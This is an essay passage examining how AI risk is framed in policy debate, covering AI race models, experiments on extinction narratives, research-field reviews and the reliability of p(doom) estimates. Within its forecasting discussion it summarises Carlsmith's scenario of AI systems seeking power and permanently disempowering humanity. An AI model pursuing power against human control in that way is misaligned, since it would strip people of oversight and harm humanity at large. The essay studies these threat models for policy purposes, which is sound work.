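The hazard model has its own advantage, which is that it covers the whole economy. If 10,000 employers answer Jasanoff's questions sensibly, each may have a defensible plan, but together they may still leave millions of people without work. Nobody would see this by looking at the insurer alone. Chin's flowchart traces the process from widespread use to people who can't pay for necessities, and so gives a government a reason to act even when no single employer has behaved badly. One could ask Jasanoff's questions about a whole economy too, but somebody would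 first have to model how the separate decisions add up.

### What modellers can add

Modellers would answer that any model leaves things out, and that leaving something out is not the same as denying it. Armstrong and his co-authors say in a footnote that one could refine their model, for example by giving the teams different levels of enmity, but that the simple version is enough to gain useful insights. Modellers could add that a model's fixed terms are at least visible, so a critic who dislikes one can change it and see what happens.

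Later researchers have changed several of these assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It also allows the cost of losing control to exceed the value of winning, which Armstrong and his co-authors did not. In this model, a state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

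Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the state with the more capable technology is fairly sure to win (a value of 0.1 for what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty). By their formulas, if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, each state will race even if the other pauses. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause even if the other races. In between, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other. Adding the choice to pause, which was missing in 2013, means that a race is no longer inevitable and that governments have a reason to argue about how bad a catastrophe would be.

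Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed from a complete stop to full racing, and change it at any time. If the danger is low enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, but a lasting joint pause is not when the firms start level. At intermediate danger, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high danger, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge this in a footnote and add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of society's losses. This is a good way to handle an omission, because readers learn how it affects the result.

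Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy from the 2013 model, in which teams were safest when they knew nothing. In their model, a firm that can hide its latest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Among the many differences between the models, an important one is that the 2013 teams choose their safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. Regulators deciding whether AI companies should publish their capabilities could reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used, and would need to know which simplification was responsible.

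The prize can vary too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies as AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it takes 69 months, with a chance of about 4 per cent. These figures depend on inputs from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

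Gan then asks how much of the gap comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and how much from each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap, although the contest's share falls to 65 per cent when averaged over both orders of removal. The 2013 model fixed the value of the prize, whereas Gan can vary it and can also remove the contest, which on these figures is the main reason the companies move so fast. Gan also criticises the White House Accord of September 2026 on this basis. The Accord, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits, does not limit speed or change the contest, so in the model the companies race as fast as before.

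Even so, Gan's common rule is the best one for the companies as a group. Gan points out that it leaves out consumers and any losses to other people. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) goes further by including a regulator who limits how fast a firm may develop a technology, to protect the wider society from the firm's risk-taking.

Experimenters face the same choice about what to hold constant. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied only the largest private risk participants could face, and kept the rival and the incentive to get ahead the same. It can therefore help explain why competitors take risks once in a race, but it can't show whether they would have chosen to enter one.

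### When the reply succeeds

For racing, the modellers' reply is mostly convincing, because the critics' complaint was correct about the early model but not about modelling in general. In 2013 critics could complain that the model assumed a race, but by 2026 other modellers had added a pause, a range of speeds, a divisible set of motives and a regulator. Each addition let modellers study a question the early model had left out, and some of the results were surprising.

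The reply is weaker when a remedy that looks good in the model damages something the model leaves out, as with the mergers. Someone could add a term for the danger of monopoly, but until then the advice is one-sided as well as incomplete. A modeller who recommends a policy should at least ask what else that policy would change.

The reply also fails when the missing question is not about an amount. A modeller can add a term for how income losses differ between older and younger staff, or for how much people dislike being ignored. But the insurer's staff may believe they have a right to take part in the decision. If the model treats this as a dislike worth £500 a person, then paying everyone £600 counts as solving the problem, even if the insurer consults nobody. The staff would still object that they had no part in the decision, and more accurate figures would not answer that objection.

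A modeller could rightly say that a model isn't meant to decide what rights people have. This makes displacement a harder case for the reply than racing, where many of the missing questions did concern probabilities and payoffs. A legislature, a court or a union therefore has to take up the question of rights. If officials have only the flowchart, they may choose between retraining and benefits and believe they have considered all the options.

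## Whether risk framing narrows debate in practice

An official who reads a narrow analysis can still ask about what it leaves out. According to the causal version of the framing critique, talk of risk makes such questions rarer or easier to ignore. In debates about AI, critics usually make the more specific distraction argument, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

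*Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a well-known example of the distraction argument, a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and seriously discuss "actual risks" instead. The editors wanted to change which risks people discussed, while the framing critique questions whether to treat these issues as risks at all, so the distraction argument is narrower. Even if talk of doomsday doesn't distract people from other risks, calling job losses a risk could still make people less likely to ask who decided on them.

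### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments in the first half of 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

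The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. Those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
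|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly different from zero, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42 narrowly misses the usual threshold, so it deserves some attention. But the third study did not reproduce that fall, although it had more participants and each rated every statement rather than one chosen at random. Judging by its reported P-value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans.

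Ratings are a weak test of distraction because a participant can give every danger 9 out of 10, whereas an editor with one front page or a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about AI policies and a petition, which come closer to forcing such a choice, but their published test of the distraction argument uses only the ratings. Responses to five headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage, or how the people who set budgets react.

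The experiment also did not test the framing critique as a whole, because every headline about a danger framed it as some kind of risk. To test that, another group would have to read headlines that present the same job losses as somebody's decision, covering who chose to automate an office and whether the staff had agreed.

In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further, saying that Hoes had checked the claim that it does and that the claim "simply is not true". Her experiments support that stronger conclusion only for what people say just after reading a few headlines.

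Some campaigners now doubt that talk of extinction holds the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They find that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is probably not distracting many citizens from worrying about their work. Their finding also fits Beck's expectation that people become politically interested once they feel they are in danger themselves.

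### Legislators, companies and budgets

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) focus on institutions and reconstruct the distraction argument from media articles as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, allows technology executives to dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, leads companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't yet exist. The second is that, if so, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

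Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about AI. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates, and in industries such as tobacco they used their position to play risks down. Companies also react quickly when their current products embarrass them. In early 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

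Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede there may be some distraction. For instance, a developer worried about bias might work on cleaning the training data, which a colleague worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

The evidence Swoboda and colleagues cite doesn't show what would have happened without the alarm about catastrophe, which is hard to establish. Newsom's veto shows that a politician can reject a bill about catastrophe, but legislators had already spent time on it, and nobody knows what else they would have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, though it might have grown more otherwise. Suppose a research funder spends £4 million of its £10 million budget on AI and work. Ministers become alarmed about extinction and double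 the budget to £20 million, but spending on work stays at £4 million. One side can truthfully say that nobody cut this research, and the other that its share fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Whether the alarm cost the researchers any money depends on what ministers would otherwise have done with the extra £10 million.

One of the co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Readers can check the reasoning, but the authors chose the examples. They also use "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, so their conclusion may not apply to gradual disempowerment, which people could survive.

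Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, point to a possible trade-off inside companies. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with abuse on their platforms. This is the right kind of evidence because a company has to divide its money between the two. But a company that wanted to save money might have cut those teams even if it had not invested in AI safety research.

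### What researchers write about

Researchers' attention is easier to observe because they publish their work. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for articles about existential risk from AI. They found 233 records, and were left with 188 after removing duplicates, 110 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full articles. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the final 81.

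They found that almost none of the 81 discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as infrastructure, corporate power and politics. AI usually appeared as an autonomous agent whose abilities kept growing. In one exception, Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, return on capital. In another, Thorstad argues that limited resources and the laws of physics will slow AI's growth.

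The search probably explains part of this result. Its terms included "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "human extinction" and phrases for rogue or uncontrollable AI, so it could easily miss an article about competition between companies. It also excluded preprints, where much of the work on structural risk appears. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses the economy and the state at length, came out a few months after the search, and Critch had published his story of the Production Web on an internet forum. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that critical voices seem to publish outside the two databases. They don't say how many of the 81 articles mention corporate power, but they have published the list, so others could count those articles.

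The review is good evidence for the weakest version of the critique, that analyses framed in terms of risk omit certain questions, at least in this part of the literature. It can't show that the framing caused the omissions. Bareis and colleagues suggest another reason, that the articles were written mostly by computer scientists, with some analytical philosophers. People in those fields might say little about companies whatever they were writing about. Bareis and colleagues also call the omissions "strategic ignorance", which suggests a motive that the articles alone can't establish.

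In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety, including preprints and work by leading laboratories, with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, up to July 2025. The safety papers mostly focused on anticipating and reducing risks from what AI can do, while the ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms. But both groups of papers raised concerns about transparency and inadequate governance, so safety researchers write about institutions to some extent. The analysis covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a discussion of corporate power deeper in a paper. It also can't show how much of the difference comes from framing and how much from people who care about injustice being more likely to go into AI ethics.

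Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe how questions can be neglected without anyone being distracted. If two groups share a conference and divide the work, with one studying fairness and the other studying alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, important problems between the two can go unstudied. Job displacement could easily be one of them, if ethicists think the loss of most jobs is too speculative and safety researchers think the loss of some jobs is a matter for economists.

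### Three manifestos

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) closely read only three texts. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that superintelligent AI will probably wipe out humanity. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, calls for faster technological growth and free markets. The third text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants technology to serve marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare how the texts imagine the future, the social order, the role of science, and people's power to change course. They find all three deterministic and argue that such stories leave policymakers with fewer options.

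"Deterministic" seems too strong for at least two of them. MIRI expects a catastrophe unless governments act together, and wants them to create an "off switch" for AI development. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't claiming that the patient's death is inevitable. MIRI's text leaves very few options, but MIRI also asks whether anyone should build such systems, one of the questions that risk framing is supposed to exclude. DAIR asks this too, for different reasons, and treats refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice.

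Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse one text per group, so they can show that a position exists and what a prominent statement of it emphasises, but not what is typical of the group. They also say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and leave that question to future interviews. The comparison does suggest that other framings can narrow debate too. Andreessen presents AI as a benefit while dismissing almost every alternative to free markets.

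### Who gains from the frame

For the remaining version of the critique to hold, someone who benefits from the frame must have helped choose it, and research on the AI safety community offers some candidates. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community that has grown since the early 2000s around existential risk and effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. The community spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, and later bring its assumptions to a job at an AI company or in government.

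A frame can spread in this way without anybody suppressing the alternatives, because newcomers may not meet people who ask other questions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of its organisations and projects. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". This suggests that the frame did not depend on one donor's interests, although other donors may have replaced him.

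AI companies are more plausible beneficiaries. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents about safety from three chatbot companies. The companies describe risk as broad and urgent, and say companies can manage it through constant monitoring, internal committees and gradual release. They divide responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who would be accountable for a failure, much as Beck would have expected.

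This comes closest to the evidence the third version needs, because the companies chose these words and benefit if readers see the companies as the right people to manage the danger. It doesn't show that they invented the frame, since others had been discussing catastrophic AI for years. The documents also can't show whether readers were persuaded.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, goes further and claims that terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate. One of Wang's examples, SB 1047, doesn't fit the commercial part of this claim very well. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it might burden California's AI companies. Companies might still prefer talk of catastrophe to stricter rules on present harms, but in this case such talk nearly led to a law that could have cost them money.

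Wang's political example is more convincing. Wang argues that US controls on chip exports to China are mostly about competition, but start to look like safety measures once people fear what would happen if China won an AI race. Someone who thinks the controls make the race more dangerous then appears to be arguing against safety. Here the frame may help people who already wanted to compete, even if they didn't create it.

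Talk of existential risk did not shut down debate at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 either. Wang recounts that Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked rhetorically whether explicit deepfakes are "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. Harris used the summit's own vocabulary to change the subject. But a vice-president can expect people to listen when they would not listen to a call-centre worker.

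The editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper make the broader claim that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). The ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected are evidence against a strong form of this claim, because the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional body for computer scientists, helps to run both conferences, and injustice is one of their main themes.

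### A study that could settle the matter

None of this research compares an institution before and after its framing changed. Researchers could find a parliamentary committee or public funder whose remit changed on a known date, say from "AI and work" to "AI risk". They could then collect its agendas and budgets from several years before and after the change and sort each item by the question it addressed, such as how likely a harm is, who benefits, or who decides. The people sorting the items should not know which period each one came from.

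Researchers would also need a similar body that kept its old remit, since events such as the release of ChatGPT changed everybody's agenda. Suppose items about who decides fell from 30 to 15 per cent of the agenda at the first body and from 30 to 25 per cent at the second. The change of frame could then account for about 10 points of the 15-point fall at the first. To find out whose interests were involved, they would need early drafts of the new remit and records of who asked for which wording.

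However, a committee may change its remit because its members have already lost interest in the old questions, in which case the new frame would not have caused the loss of interest. A funder could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of its potential applicants to receive a call for research on "the risks of AI at work" and sending the other half a call for research on "decisions about AI at work", with the same money and rules. Reviewers who had not seen the calls would count how many proposals in each group addressed who should make decisions about AI at work. If the question were equally common in both groups, it would be hard to argue that risk framing narrows debate among researchers, though ministers might still respond differently.

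## Whether probability estimates of AI catastrophe open or close argument

People who worry about AI often ask one another for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. A critic of risk framing might expect such numbers to end discussion, because someone who hears "5 per cent" can accept or reject the figure but has little else to talk about. Forecasters expect them to open discussion, because two people who say "5 per cent" and "50 per cent" at least know that they disagree.

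### Engineers who had to show their working

The American historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantification when outsiders distrust their judgement. An engineer who says that in her experience a valley needs a dam is asking people to trust her. If she shows that the dam's benefits are 1.5 times its costs under a published rule, the answer seems not to depend on her judgement. For the same reason, a stranger can use the figure without knowing anything about whoever produced it.

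Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts that in the early twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. From 1936 a federal law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Around 1940 utility companies and railroads began to attack the Corps' numbers, and rival federal agencies calculated benefits differently. Standard rules grew out of these conflicts. Porter (2007) adds in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up.

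French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, helped found the theory behind the method in the 1840s. But they belonged to a secure, prestigious elite that few outsiders could challenge, so they could treat a calculation as an aid to their judgement and depart from it when they saw fit. The comparison covers only two countries, but it explains why some of the best mathematicians in public service had some of the loosest rules.

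The Corps' numbers both opened and closed argument. A railroad's accountants could challenge an estimate of benefits more easily than they could challenge an engineer's instinct, but they had to argue about costs and benefits. A family that simply did not want to leave the valley could dispute the price of its farm, but the calculation did not account for its refusal to sell.

### Six guesses multiplied together

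Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, shows his working in much the same way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He divided the scenario into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

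| Claim about the world by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
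| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to above 10. He asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the six claims, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admitted his central estimate varied with his mood.

Halving the second probability, from 80 to 40 per cent, also halves the total, to about 2.6 per cent. Carlsmith's own doubt about the strength of incentives is technical, since he thinks collections of narrow tools might do most jobs as well as one system that makes plans. But incentives also depend on policy. A legislature could make companies pay for all the harm their systems do, or a government could refuse to buy those systems. In the table, the strength of incentives looks like a fact about the future to predict, and a reader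 may forget that people can change it.

Carlsmith could fairly reply that he set aside the question of what to do. A legislator can also see from his method, but not from a single figure, that weaker incentives would make this catastrophe less likely. Bareis and colleagues want discussion to move from the worst possible consequences of AI to the conditions that would have to hold first. Carlsmith's second claim names such a condition, though readers can't identify it from the final 5 per cent alone.

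Policy affects the other probabilities too. Carlsmith expects regulation, liability and market pressure to prevent some disasters, but he is pessimistic about international coordination. Competition makes him more worried about careless deployment, though he gives it no separate probability. His total estimate therefore includes a guess about how governments and companies will behave.

A reader who commented on an essay about such estimates used an asteroid to explain why this matters. If one were heading for Earth and everybody was sure that governments would deflect it, the probability of a disaster would be close to zero, but a government that took this as a reason to do nothing would bring the disaster about. Astronomers can avoid the confusion by first calculating what would happen if nobody acted. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this for AI, because people have to build it,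 and companies try to make it controllable anyway to sell it.

### What experts estimate now

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by asking for separate probabilities under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) did this in May and June 2026 with a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Few other surveys show so directly how much experts think the risk depends on the speed of development. But the question presents speed as something that happens to people, although companies and governments help to decide it.

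The Institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030. This is a forecast of a policy decision, and the officials who could make that decision can read it. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on first release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Such strict wording makes it possible to score a forecast, but it also excludes a decision that many readers would think relevant.

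The research group AI Impacts published another survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, received replies from about a tenth, and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

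Wording can change the answers a great deal. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the date for an even chance of every occupation being automated at 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 56 years is hard to explain. Answers to the extinction question seem more stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question in 2023 all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

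Who answers seems to matter more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to a similar question from an audience at Harvard. Most people who attend such an event are presumably already interested in the danger. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors gave figures of 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that too little was known to estimate it. A median of the figures would leave out this last group.

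### What happened when forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether arguing over probability estimates brings them closer together, in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and is described in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that they were supposed to converge and did not. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

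The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people sceptical about the danger and 11 concerned about it. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that the aim was to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Much of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works rather than from beliefs about AI in particular.

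This is useful to know, and people might not have discovered it if everyone had merely called the risk "serious" or "exaggerated". The numbers let them trace a specific disagreement, though not resolve it.

### Estimates for unemployment and concentrated power

None of these estimates shows how likely the structural pathways are. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who fears a slow loss of human influence and another who fears an engineered virus could both answer 10 per cent.

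The closest thing to an estimate of structural harm is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They thought 18 of these had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical measures to reduce the risks, the number fell to five, including "inequality & unemployment" and "power centralization".

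The comparison with and without such measures treats policy as a choice. The study also asked who was responsible for dealing with the risks, and the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers and governing bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. A survey about risk can therefore ask about responsibility, which critics expect it to omit.

However, the threshold for an economic catastrophe was quite low. A loss of more than $100 billion could qualify, and two million workers who each lost $50,000 in pay would reach that figure. This would be terrible for them, but far less severe than the losses *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

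The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees roughly a one in four chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The forecasters who expected more countries to change said that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. But a country could still be classified as a democracy even if its elections were hollowed out in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

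There is less evidence about racing. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the Delphi study placed the AI race among the top five threats. But adding the race's probability to those of accidents and wars would count some disasters twice, as with the Uber crash.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Defenders of forecasting stress that it holds people to account. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenarios. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also analysed 1.7 million words of the forecasters' reasoning, so readers can examine more than the median forecasts.

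Some forecasts can be tested quickly. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, a new result put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecast will probably prove too low, whereas someone who had predicted only "steady progress" could still claim to have been right.

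The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasts of this sort, and Narayanan is one of Murphy's co-authors. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not rely on probabilities of extinction. They start from the problem Knight described, that a unique event has no similar cases to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters of AI extinction are guessing, because they have neither past cases nor a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

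Narayanan and Kapoor caution against trusting people's estimates of rare dangers just because they have predicted other things well, since a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating such dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

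They overstate this when they call such exaggeration undetectable. Testing the second forecaster on rare events alone could reveal it. If she gave 1,000 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance each, about ten should happen, and if none did, her exaggeration would be obvious. This test could not show whether someone who is good at predicting rare floods or bankruptcies is also good at predicting the end of humanity. That limit comes from the lack of similar cases, which is the most convincing part of the argument.

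Their other objection is about democracy. If a government bans the open release of AI models, some companies and users will be worse off, and they are entitled to a reason they can examine. A 3 per cent estimate from a forecaster with a good record does not give them one. This objection resembles Jasanoff's complaint that prediction can pre-empt politics, though Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike many STS scholars, do not object to probability in principle.

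However, if nobody can say whether the chance of extinction is 0.01 or 10 per cent, nobody can be confident that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and that claim needs evidence too. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. But people exposed to danger from a company's system have not agreed to it either, so it is unclear why only the restriction needs a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do good whether the risk is large or negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but a government considering a pause in AI development may have to judge how large the danger is.

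Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The remainder represents what the expert doesn't know. One expert might consider the evidence complete, with 25 per cent of it pointing towards catastrophe and 75 per cent away. Another might think the evidence supports catastrophe to a degree of only 0.1 per cent and safety to a degree of 0.3 per cent, with the rest unknown. Both could report a probability of 25 per cent, because the second expert's evidence also divides one to three. A minister might reasonably prepare for a known danger after hearing the first expert, and fund research after hearing the second.

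Lohn's method answers much of Stirling's objection to using probabilities where there is mostly ignorance. But its results would be harder to fit into a headline, and experts might disagree as widely about how much they don't know as they now do about the danger.

### Numbers among friends

Porter's theory explains why people use numbers to persuade strangers who distrust them, but people in the AI safety community that Ahmed and her co-authors studied also exchange numbers with friends and colleagues. Porter's theory implies that such a close community should need numbers less, as the French engineers did.

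Carlsmith gives a different reason for using probability estimates. He thinks he can communicate his best guess better with a number than with a phrase like "significant risk", and that a number makes it easier for others to disagree productively. He also warns that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for being worried about AI, which may distort his judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. People could easily use a number both to communicate a best guess and to show commitment, and neither use depends on hiding who produced it.

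Many of the numbers that reach the public are just as personal. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to create modern AI, discussed a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", but also that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Journalists repeated the figure because it came from Hinton. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also attributes its number to a person, an Anthropic safety researcher. These figures resemble the Corps' numbers before 1940, which people accepted because they trusted the engineers.

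Surveys and tournaments fit Porter's account better. A median has no single author, and published rules limit what the organisers can do with the answers. Such numbers are easy to repeat, but their meaning can be lost in the repetition. NDTV reduced the Delphi study to "a 10 per cent chance" that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. The experts had put 18 separate risks above 10 per cent each. If those risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the right figure may be much lower, but 10 per cent is less than the experts gave for any one of the 18.

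Unlike the Corps' calculations, AI estimates also come with no rule about what follows from them. A flood-control project's benefits had to exceed its costs, but no government has to act when p(doom) reaches 10 per cent. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a figure of 15 per cent and described herself as an optimist about technology. Because people can interpret such a number so differently, it is unlikely to end an argument about policy.

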